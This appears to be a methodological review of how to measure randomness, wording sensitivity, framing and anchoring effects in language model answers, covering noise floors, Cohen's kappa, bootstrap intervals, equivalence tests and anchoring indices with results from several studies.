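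High agreement can also mean that there was little to disagree about. Jack and colleagues looked at 7,763 cases in which neither company's model usually recommended a particular brand, and sorted them by where the brand dropped out: it never came up, it came up in the search but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The two companies' models matched in 95.1% of cases. However, the brand had simply never come up in about 96% of cases for each company, so two unrelated models with those frequencies would match 93.0% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

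κ = (0.951 − 0.930) / (1 − 0.930) ≈ 0.29

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the 450 cases where at least one company's model mentioned the brand, the two models' answers matched only 15% of the time.

### How many runs are enough

The share of answers that mention a brand is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of runs. Suppose a brand appears in 36 of 60 runs, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or 6.3 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 12 points either way. The true share could reasonably be anywhere from 48% to 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, or 240.

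Changes over time are harder to establish because both measurements contain error. With 60 runs a week, the margin of error on the difference between two weeks is about 17 percentage points, so a brand's measured fall from 60% to 45% might be due to chance.

That margin applies to one exact prompt, but customers word their prompts differently. In its work with Gumshoe, SparkToro asked hundreds of people to write their own prompts for the same need. SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* reports that the average similarity in meaning between those prompts was 0.081, on a scale where identical prompts score 1.

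Jack and colleagues found that even a small rewording, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), reduced the overlap between answers to 0.29. That is far below the overlap between runs of an identical prompt. The disagreement between those identical runs is the noise floor, against which any effect of wording must be compared. The overlap fell further, to 0.135, when the new wording added a restriction such as a country or a company size. The researchers treat both results as a problem for tracking tools, but only the first is clearly a fault in the model, because a startup with fewer than 50 employees may well need different software from a bank.

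Running a single prompt more times reduces sampling error but not the error that comes from the choice of wording. Someone who can do 240 runs and wants to know what answers customers see would learn more from running 40 differently worded prompts six times each than from running one prompt 240 times.

### Questions with a right answer

Factual questions are also difficult to test because the right answer may change during the test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. Full Fact's staff marked by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria were factuality,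 transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency. To count as consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also repeatedly presented old figures and policies as current, and several gave rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

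Simply counting matching answers can give an up-to-date chatbot a lower consistency score than an outdated one. If a benefit rate changed during a ten-week test with daily questions, an accurate chatbot would have to change its answer that day, which would lower its score, while a chatbot that quoted last year's rate every day would score as perfectly consistent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles with fixed answers to avoid facts that change over time. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

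These measures distinguish a model's best performance from its worst. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, its single-try score is 83%. Any four of those runs include at least one success, so its score for succeeding at least once in four tries is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs leave out the failure, so its score for succeeding all four times is 33%. The strictest measure requires four successes on each of the four variants, or 16 correct answers in a row.

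| Model | Single try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Small differences in single-try scores become much larger when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points over 16 answers. Part of the 29.4-point gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% over 16 answers.

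These figures probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On families without pictures, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. Individual human raters working without tools answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, but nobody tested whether the same person would succeed four times in a row.

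### What agreement reveals about accuracy

People often check a model's answer by asking again, which is partly reliable because guesses are more likely to change than answers the model knows. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers were the same. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 62% of the time overall. It was consistent on half of the general knowledge questions, and on those it was right 86% of the time.

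The same check failed badly when a model had little knowledge of the subject. On a medical exam with five options per question, BioMistral-7B was consistent on 75% of the questions at temperature 0.3, but only 34% of those consistent answers were correct. People who need to ask a medical question can rarely tell whether a model has enough medical knowledge for the check to be useful.

Larger models gave much steadier answers. On the general knowledge test at temperature 0.3, Pinhanez and colleagues found these shares of questions with consistent answers:

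| Model | Size group | Consistent | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Small | 79% | 22% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | Small | 74% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Medium | 98% | 18% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Medium | 99% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Medium | 96% | 15% |

All of these models are now old, and the larger ones may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make their answers more consistent. Mixtral, the most consistent model in the table, still got nearly a third of the questions wrong. Asking it again would almost never have exposed a mistake, because it tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

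Current models show the same pattern at much higher accuracy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries instead of one raised its chance of at least one correct answer by 0.1 percentage points. If its errors had been independent, at a rate of 2.2% per answer, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna gained more than 10 percentage points from the extra tries, so asking it the same question repeatedly would have exposed many of its errors. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model failed in all six runs.

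Asking a different model is of limited help because models tend to struggle with the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles with four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of their 89 failed runs.

A model's average score can also be stable when its answers are not. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B averaged 42.8% on the general knowledge test, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points over ten repetitions, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 11% of the questions. Its score stayed stable because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost each time. On a large test, this can happen with almost any amount of variation in the answers. A model with an even chance of getting each of the medical exam's 1,273 questions right would score close to 50% every time, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

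## How a framing effect is told apart from random variation

Repeating one prompt shows how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. To show that wording affects the answers, a researcher needs to compare at least two prompts and rule out every other explanation for any difference.

### Building the experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether describing outcomes as losses makes a model less likely to choose a safe option over a gamble. Each step of a sound design rules out another possible explanation for the result.

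| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Write two prompts that differ only in the wording under test | The prompts described different problems |
| Send each prompt as a fresh run, and mix the two wordings in time | The model stuck to an earlier answer, or the server was busier for one wording |
| Randomise the order of the options and their labels | The model prefers whatever comes first, or the letter A |
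| Use many scenarios | One story has a peculiarity of its own |
| Paraphrase each scenario | Any rewording would have moved the answers as much |
| Run each prompt many times | Chance |
| Fix a rule for invalid and undecided answers in advance | One wording led to more refusals, and dropping them skewed the comparison |
| Record the exact model version and settings | The company changed the model partway through |

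Gain and loss prompts can differ in more than their framing, and these differences are easy to miss. Chandramouli and Gernand started with four scenarios. An outbreak and a reserve fund always had gain wording, while a storm and a wildfire always had loss wording, so a difference in responses between the two wordings could have come from the topics. For the models, they added a mirrored version of each scenario so that every topic appeared in both wordings. They also randomly assigned the safe option to A or B on every run.

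Refusals and undecided answers need as much care as other answers, because excluding them can distort the measured effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of two groups. The model refused in 0% to 24% of runs, depending on the condition. Bose's software at first counted these refusals as unreadable, because they contained curly apostrophes that its list of refusal phrases lacked. Excluding them would have removed a larger share of runs from some conditions than from others, so the remaining runs might not have been comparable. Undecided answers can matter even more. In the advice study by Zhang and colleagues, 98.1% of the changes between gain and loss wording were to or from "uncertain", so discarding those answers would have removed almost the whole effect.

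A researcher should also record what the model did, which may differ from what the request specified. Chandramouli and Gernand requested "gpt-4.1" and logged the dated version that generated the reply. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) set a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens for DeepSeek-R1, but the model exceeded it in 79% of runs.

A study that doesn't compare a framing change with a paraphrase can report a false effect, however many times it runs each prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is not evidence of gender bias on its own. They also revisited an earlier study of medical triage with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Changes to the patient's gender or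 writing style had more effect than random variation in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

The baseline paraphrases also have to change about as much text as the treatment does, because the amount of rewording can affect how many answers change. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the smaller Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when 5% of the text was reworded, and 14% when 60% was reworded. Some paraphrases will alter the meaning by accident, which makes the baseline too high and can hide a real effect.

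*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that rewording prompts changed scores more than rerunning identical tests did, in this case in tests of how models use software tools. Across reruns on two models hosted by Groq and one Gemini model, overall scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. A small pilot study could detect the noise but could not measure it precisely.

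### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a model picks the safe option in 84 of 120 runs under gain wording and in 60 of 120 under loss wording. The shares are 70% and 50%, so the difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 120 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.062

and 1.96 times that is about 12 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 8 to 32 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, although its size remains uncertain.

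Many studies instead report a flip rate, the share of cases where the answer differs between the two wordings. If the researcher draws one answer from each wording, the two disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 50%. That figure alone overstates the effect of the wording, because two answers to the same wording also disagree 42% of the time under gain wording and 50% of the time under loss wording. The average is 46%, so the change of wording adds only 4 percentage points.

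Those 4 points are the square of the 20-point difference, since 0.2² = 0.04. This always holds when there are two possible answers. Let p and q be the chances of a safe choice under the two wordings. Then

disagreement across wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

average disagreement within a wording = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = p + q − p² − q²

excess = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

A raw flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the noise floor. If the model is evenly split under one wording, the flip rate is 50% whatever the split under the other, so the true shift could be 0, 20 or 50 points. Subtracting the noise floor solves this problem, but it leaves the square of the shift, which makes modest effects look tiny. A 10-point shift adds just 1 point of disagreement. The difference in proportions between the two wordings is easier to interpret and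 also shows the direction of the shift.

In Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs, answers disagreed 7.1% of the time within a wording and 34.3% of the time across wordings. By the identity, with three possible answers, the 27-point excess equals half the sum of the squared differences in answer probabilities between wordings, averaged over all the prompts. Every prompt could have shifted by about 52 points between two answers, or about 27% of prompts could have switched completely while the rest stayed the same. The second is probably closer to what happened, because the temperature was zero.

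### Why more runs cannot replace more scenarios

Now suppose the 120 runs per wording consisted of 30 runs on each of four scenarios, and that loss wording reduced the safe choices by 15, 6, 3 and 0 runs. The effects are 50, 20, 10 and 0 percentage points, which still average 20. The interval of 8 to 32 points describes what to expect from rerunning the same four scenarios. To predict the effect on a fifth scenario, someone would need to know how much the effect varies between scenarios.

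For estimating the average effect across scenarios, the study has four observations, not 240. Their standard deviation is 21.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 10.8. With only four observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −14 to 54 points, so the data are consistent with no average effect. Running each prompt a thousand times would narrow the interval only somewhat, because much of the spread comes from differences between scenarios.

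With more scenarios, researchers can use a clustered bootstrap. A program draws as many scenarios as the original study had, at random from the study's list and allowing repeats. It keeps all the runs of a scenario together, recalculates the effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues did this 5,000 times with their 240 scenarios and got an interval of 30.5% to 34.4% for the share of cases in which the wording changed the recommendation.

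The bootstrap fails with very few scenarios. In the invented example, none of the four effects was negative, so no resample could average below zero and the bootstrap would understate the uncertainty. Kraishan had five scenarios for each bias and relied on a t-test over the five averages. For loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, all seven models scored in the same direction, with an average of −0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the five scenarios differed so much that the confidence interval extended past zero, to +0.03.

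A single scenario can also dominate the results of a real study. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four cards with more details about the options before choosing. This nearly eliminated the gap between wordings for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in every scenario except the outbreak, where the loss version stated that 400 people would die. The two models chose the safe option there in 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their intervals mostly reflect variation between runs and that the results may not hold for new scenarios.

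### When no difference appears

A statistically non-significant result may mean that wording has no effect, or that the study was too small to find one. If the invented model had picked the safe option in 60 of 120 runs under both wordings, the measured difference would be zero, but the confidence interval would extend about 13 points either way, so an effect of 10 points would still be plausible.

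An equivalence test requires evidence that any framing effect is small. The researcher decides beforehand what shift would be too small to matter, such as 10 percentage points in either direction, and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. If the model is evenly split between two answers, reaching that conclusion takes almost 200 runs per wording, even when the measured difference is zero.

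Chandramouli and Gernand set their threshold at 10 points after the first 360 runs and before the remaining 11,160. With four cards, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 4 points and an interval that ended at 9.4, so it passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 7 points, but its interval extended beyond 10, so they called the result inconclusive. A separate regression still found a statistically significant effect of wording in GPT-4.1, so it passed despite having a small effect. Two of the 24 combinations of model and number of cards passed at 10 points, but none would have passed at 5 and six would have passed at 15.

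### Scoring thirty biases on one scale

Malberg and colleagues needed a common score for biases as different as anchoring and the bandwagon effect. Each of their tests fills two templates with the same details. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment version only adds a question beforehand about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. GPT-4o wrote the details for 30,000 tests, five for each of 30 biases in each of 200 management scenarios. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could have affected the result.

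They tested 20 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature zero, choosing from a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the researchers reversed the order of the options in half of the tests. In its most common form, the score is

k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the first and second prompts, and k is 1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means a shift in the human direction.

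Dividing by the larger answer makes the score depend on where the shift happens. On a 7-point scale, a move between 1 and 2 counts as 0.5, while a move between 6 and 7 counts as 0.14. Kraishan, who took 30 items from the same benchmark, changed the formula to

s = k(mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and each mean covers ten runs at temperature 1. Dividing by the range of the scale gives both moves the same score, 0.17, and averaging over runs reduces the noise.

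Malberg and colleagues and Kraishan found gain-loss framing effects in opposite directions. Malberg and colleagues found an average score of +0.41, while Kraishan found −0.34, with all seven models moving against the human pattern. Kraishan suggests that newer models, a small sample of items and repeated runs may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the formulas differ. Malberg and colleagues subtract the second answer from the first, and the first is usually the control, while Kraishan subtracts the control from the treatment. Using the benchmark's values of k unchanged would therefore reverse the sign of every such score. Kraishan describes positive scores as movement in the human direction, so someone would need to check the released data before treating the reversal as real.

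An error of that kind would not affect absolute scores, which ignore direction. If loss wording made a model 30 points more cautious about surgery and 30 points less cautious about lawsuits, the signed average would be zero and the absolute average 30. The signed average shows whether the wording pushes advice one way across many users, while the absolute average shows how much a typical user's advice depends on phrasing.

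Average absolute differences, however, must be compared with the average that random variation alone would produce, because differences without signs cannot cancel out. If a model were evenly split between two answers under both wordings, ten runs of each wording would give an average absolute gap of about 18 percentage points without any framing effect. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked answers at random, and its signed scores averaged out to zero. Its average absolute score was 0.54, while the real models all scored between 0.32 and 0.41, so the random program would have ranked as the most biased by absolute score.

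Later work has tested more models on fewer biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models, testing for eight biases with 220 scenarios written by psychologists. On average, models showed the biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

### Measuring probabilities without sampling

If a model exposes its token probabilities, a researcher can compare the two response distributions without drawing any answers. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this for anchoring in six small, older models, including GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. The program calculated the probability of each answer from 0% to 100% by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then rescaled the 101 results to add up to 1. The expected answer is

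Σ i × pᵢ

where pᵢ is the rescaled probability of answer i. The effect is the difference between this figure after a high anchor and after a low one. There is no sampling error, but the need for many scenarios remains, since the 101 probabilities all come from a single prompt.

This approach can detect shifts too small to change the most likely answer, which runs at temperature zero would miss. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The probabilities, however, clearly shifted in one direction. Making a biography female lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. A shift of that size matters little when one answer is much more likely than the other, but it could change the answer when the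 two are close.

The method does not work for every model. Anthropic does not provide token probabilities for Claude, and OpenAI withholds them while GPT-6 models reason. Even when probabilities are available, those for a fixed list of answers may not match what the model would write. A conversational model might start with "Based on the information given" instead of one of those answers, and a reasoning model's probabilities depend on the reasoning that comes before the answer.

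### Famous experiments in the training data

A model's training data may describe the experiment it is given, including how people usually respond. Valencia-Clavijo therefore used the well-known question about African countries in the United Nations only to check that the method worked, and left it out of the overall results. New scenarios reduce this risk but may not remove it, since a model might recognise the design even when the story is unfamiliar.

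Bose tested both possibilities by comparing textbook versions of experiments with invented ones, and prompts that named the experiment with prompts that did not. One task copied Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of runs when the prompt named the experiment and told the model to value group harmony. It did so in only 4% when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, which suggests that it had learned the famous version. gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 97% and 86% of runs respectively, so memorised text explains little of its behaviour.

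In gpt-oss-120B, the gap between gain and loss wordings was about 2 percentage points when the prompt did not name the experiment. Naming it raised the gap to 62 points in the textbook story and 79 in an invented one. If the model had been recalling the original text, the effect should have been larger in the textbook story. It may instead have given the answers that such experiments are expected to produce.

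In the unnamed version, the model chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings, which left little room for a shift to appear, so the small gap does not prove that the model is immune to framing. Each version also used only one story. Bose's results are a good reason to avoid naming the experiment in a prompt and to use new material, but they cannot show how much memorisation contributed to the results of other studies. Invented material can also remove the knowledge that would normally help a model ignore a misleading number.

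### Forced choices

Most of these experiments make the model choose between A and B or pick a number on a scale. A user who asks for advice gets several paragraphs, which might discuss both options in the same way under either wording. A forced choice could turn a slight shift in the model's preference into the opposite recommendation.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the answer categories create the framing effect, because their models could answer "uncertain" and also wrote a short explanation. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or wording had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the risk the responses conveyed at 3.24 under gain wording and 3.51 under loss wording. Ratings of how strongly the responses directed the user rose from 3.23 to 3.55. The raters agreed only moderately, but they could see the effect in the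 text, so the answer categories did not create it.

The objection still applies to the size of the effect. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare when the models could express doubt, and removing that option would have turned every undecided answer into a "yes" or a "no". Malberg and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the model reason freely first and extracting its choice in a second step, but the smallest model they tested, Llama 3.2 1B, failed to choose in 33% of cases.

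### How much wording sensitivity comes from scoring

The belief that small changes in wording can disrupt a model's performance comes in large part from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the marks between a label and its text. They tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks, using LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and one gap with LLaMA-2-13B reached 76. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats on the same tasks and found a median gap of 6.4 points.

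Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the right option had the highest probability among the valid ones. When they instead required the reply to begin with the expected answer, the gaps were even larger. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that methods like these exaggerate the problem, because a model may give the right answer in a form the scoring does not recognise.

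One study tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions for each of six sets of questions. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions when it was scored by the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the full replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable. For mathematics, an automatic scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the model judge's.

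This is strong evidence that scoring caused much of the variation in average accuracy. It does not show that individual answers were stable, because the average can stay the same when some answers become wrong and others become right. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the replies, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 versions of the instructions changed whether the answer was correct. They find the agreement on the other 73% reassuring, but the 27% is less reassuring to someone who asks a question once, in one wording.

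*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found that individual answers were sensitive to wording. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of one set of questions correctly in their original wording, but got every paraphrase right for only 58.5% of them. Part of that drop would occur even if wording had no effect, because any random errors are more likely to appear over several attempts. Repeated runs of the original wording would be needed to separate random errors from the effect of wording.

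The dispute matters less for framing experiments than for tests of accuracy. Most framing experiments compare choices without marking them right or wrong, so they cannot mistake a synonym for a wrong answer. All 11,519 runs that Chandramouli and Gernand analysed ended in a valid A or B, so faulty answer-matching cannot explain the gaps of 27 to 79 points they found. The criticism applies more directly to studies that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, as Valencia-Clavijo did, because those probabilities can shift even when the model would have written the same answer.

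## Anchoring on a number in the prompt

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number shown beforehand. Someone might ask a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then ask how many it has. If the model's estimates are consistently higher when the first question mentions 2,500 than when it mentions 250, the number has anchored them. Anchoring is easier to measure than most framing effects, because the cause and the effect are numbers on the same scale.

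### The anchoring index

The usual measure is the anchoring index, which the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman applied to human estimates in 1995:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors have no effect on the estimates, and 1 means that the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do, as they would if people copied them. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so the index was 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical human value at 0.4 to 0.6.

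Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a logarithmic version. If the estimates are x₁ after the high anchor a₁ and x₂ after the low anchor a₂, then

index = (ln x₁ − ln x₂) / (ln a₁ − ln a₂)

For example, a quantity might have a true value of 100 and anchors of 150 and 66.7. If the model estimates 120 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one, the numerator is ln(120/95), or 0.234, and the denominator is ln(150/66.7), or 0.811. Dividing them gives an index of about 0.29.

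The ordinary formula gives 0.30 here, but the ordinary and logarithmic indexes can differ a lot when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 1,000 and 10 and estimates of 200 and 50, the ordinary index is 0.15 and the logarithmic one is 0.30. The logarithmic index treats doubling and halving as equally large errors, which suits quantities such as populations or distances, where people tend to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount.

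The logarithmic index can also be read as the weight a model gives the anchor. Suppose the model's answer x blends its own guess g with the anchor a, so that ln x = (1 − w) ln g + w ln a. Subtracting the low-anchor equation from the high-anchor one removes g, and the index equals w. An index of 0.29 therefore means that the anchor gets 29% of the weight. This figure averages the weights of the two anchors, which can differ. If the model's own guess was 100, the high anchor had a weight of 0.45 and the low one 0.13. Researchers can estimate the two weights separately if they also ask the question without an anchor.

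### When moving towards the number is reasonable

A number in a prompt may be evidence. If a user writes that a land registry lists a plot at 150 square metres, a model that had guessed 100 should raise its estimate. How far depends on how reliable each figure is. If the errors of the guess and the source are independent and roughly normal on the log scale, the best weight for the source is

w = s² / (s² + t²)

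where s is the typical size of the model's own error and t is the typical size of the source's. If both are equally reliable, the weight is 0.5. If the model's errors are half the size of the source's, it is 0.2. A random number carries no information about the quantity, so its weight should be 0.

An index of 0.4 therefore indicates a fault if the number in the prompt came from a slot machine, but may reflect good judgement if it came from a registry. In many experiments, the number is neither clearly random nor clearly informative. A question about whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords suggests that someone finds 2,500 plausible, since few people would ask whether it has more than 12 million. A reader could likewise take the 87% in the marketing test by Malberg and colleagues as a hint about the manager's plans. A model that moves towards such a number may be anchored, or it may be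 inferring, as an attentive listener would, that the number is informative.

Researchers can separate the two by presenting the same number in different ways. Jhang describes it either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. According to Jhang, AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests several ways they can enter a prompt.

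### What early tests found

In a study of anchoring first posted in December 2024, Lou and Sun gave models hints in the form of facts and expert opinions. According to Jhang's summary, stronger GPT models remained anchored even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the hint. When a prompt says to ignore a number, the number is still there, and the model still uses it to compute every later token. An expert's opinion often deserves some weight, so part of the shift may have been reasonable when the prompt did not tell the model to ignore the hint.

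Lou and Sun recommended giving the model hints from several angles, so that no single hint dominates. On the index's log scale, anchors of 150 and 66.7 are equally far from 100, so their effects should cancel if they have equal weight. But anchors of 150 and 300 both raise the estimate, so adding the second makes it worse. A user who doesn't know the answer can't be sure of choosing numbers on both sides of it.

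Huang and colleagues built a larger test, SynAnchors, with 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first answers whether the true value is higher or lower than a given number and then gives its own estimate. In the other 40, an unrelated number appears before the question. For example, a statement that a slot machine stopped on 114 comes before a question about how many kilograms a pelican weighs. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and people filtered them and looked up the true values.

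Each of 11 models normally answered every question 100 times per condition. For the two-step questions, the researchers compared answers after high and low anchors, and counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For the unrelated numbers, they compared answers with and without the extra sentence, and counted a question as anchored if the difference was significant and the average change was more than 20%.

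| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Questions anchored by an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking on | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

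Across both kinds of question, the anchored share ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B-A22B to 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A slot machine influenced the larger models much less than a comparison question did, as expected if these models partly treat the comparison as a hint. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models were at least as anchored as people. That reading of their figures is generous, because five of the 11 models had an average index below 0.4, the bottom of the human range they cite.

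The scoring also inflates the measured effect, because the researchers took the absolute value of every index, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor counted as much as one that moved towards it. The measure for unrelated numbers has a bigger problem because it averages absolute changes, which includes random variation. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 80 or 120 at random, whatever the prompt. In half of all pairs of answers nothing changes, in a quarter the answer rises by 50%, and in a quarter it falls by 33%. The average change is 21%, just over the threshold, without any anchoring. The significance test would usually stop such a question from being counted, but it doesn't correct the average change that Huang and colleagues report as the strength of the effect. Small models vary more from run to run, so part of their apparent weakness may be noise.

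The significance test also does not show that the number caused the shift. Adding any sentence about a slot machine could change the answers, as paraphrasing does, and the experiment did not include a sentence without a number for comparison.

Simple remedies did little to reduce anchoring in SynAnchors. Telling the model to think carefully raised the anchored share from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 40% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These changes are too small to interpret, but they show no sign of improvement. Supplying a relevant background fact raised the share to 50.5% in the Llama model and left it unchanged in the Qwen model. Letting the models refine their answers in a second turn raised it to 38.4% in the Llama model and 48% in the Qwen model. Making the models set out a standard before answering worked better in the Llama model, but not in the Qwen model.

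### Current models and random numbers

Jhang ran the most recent study and published its plan in October 2026, before the main data collection. The test used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. The high anchor was the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5, so a true value of 100 gave anchors of 150 and 66.7. In one pair of prompts, the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator, and the model also had to say whether the true answer was higher or lower. In another pair, the same number came from "a reliable reference source". Each prompt was a separate run.

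The table gives the average logarithmic index, with 95% intervals for the random numbers. The last column gives the share of questions that each model could already answer correctly in a trial with ten other questions.

| Model | Random number | Reliable source | Answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium effort | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 | 70% |
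| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | 0.00 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 | 15% |

Random numbers had little average effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Qwen3-8B's indices for random numbers and for the reliable source are more likely noise than real effects. The first was 0.95, which would mean almost complete copying, but its interval includes zero. The second was negative, which would mean that the model moved away from a trusted number while following a random one.

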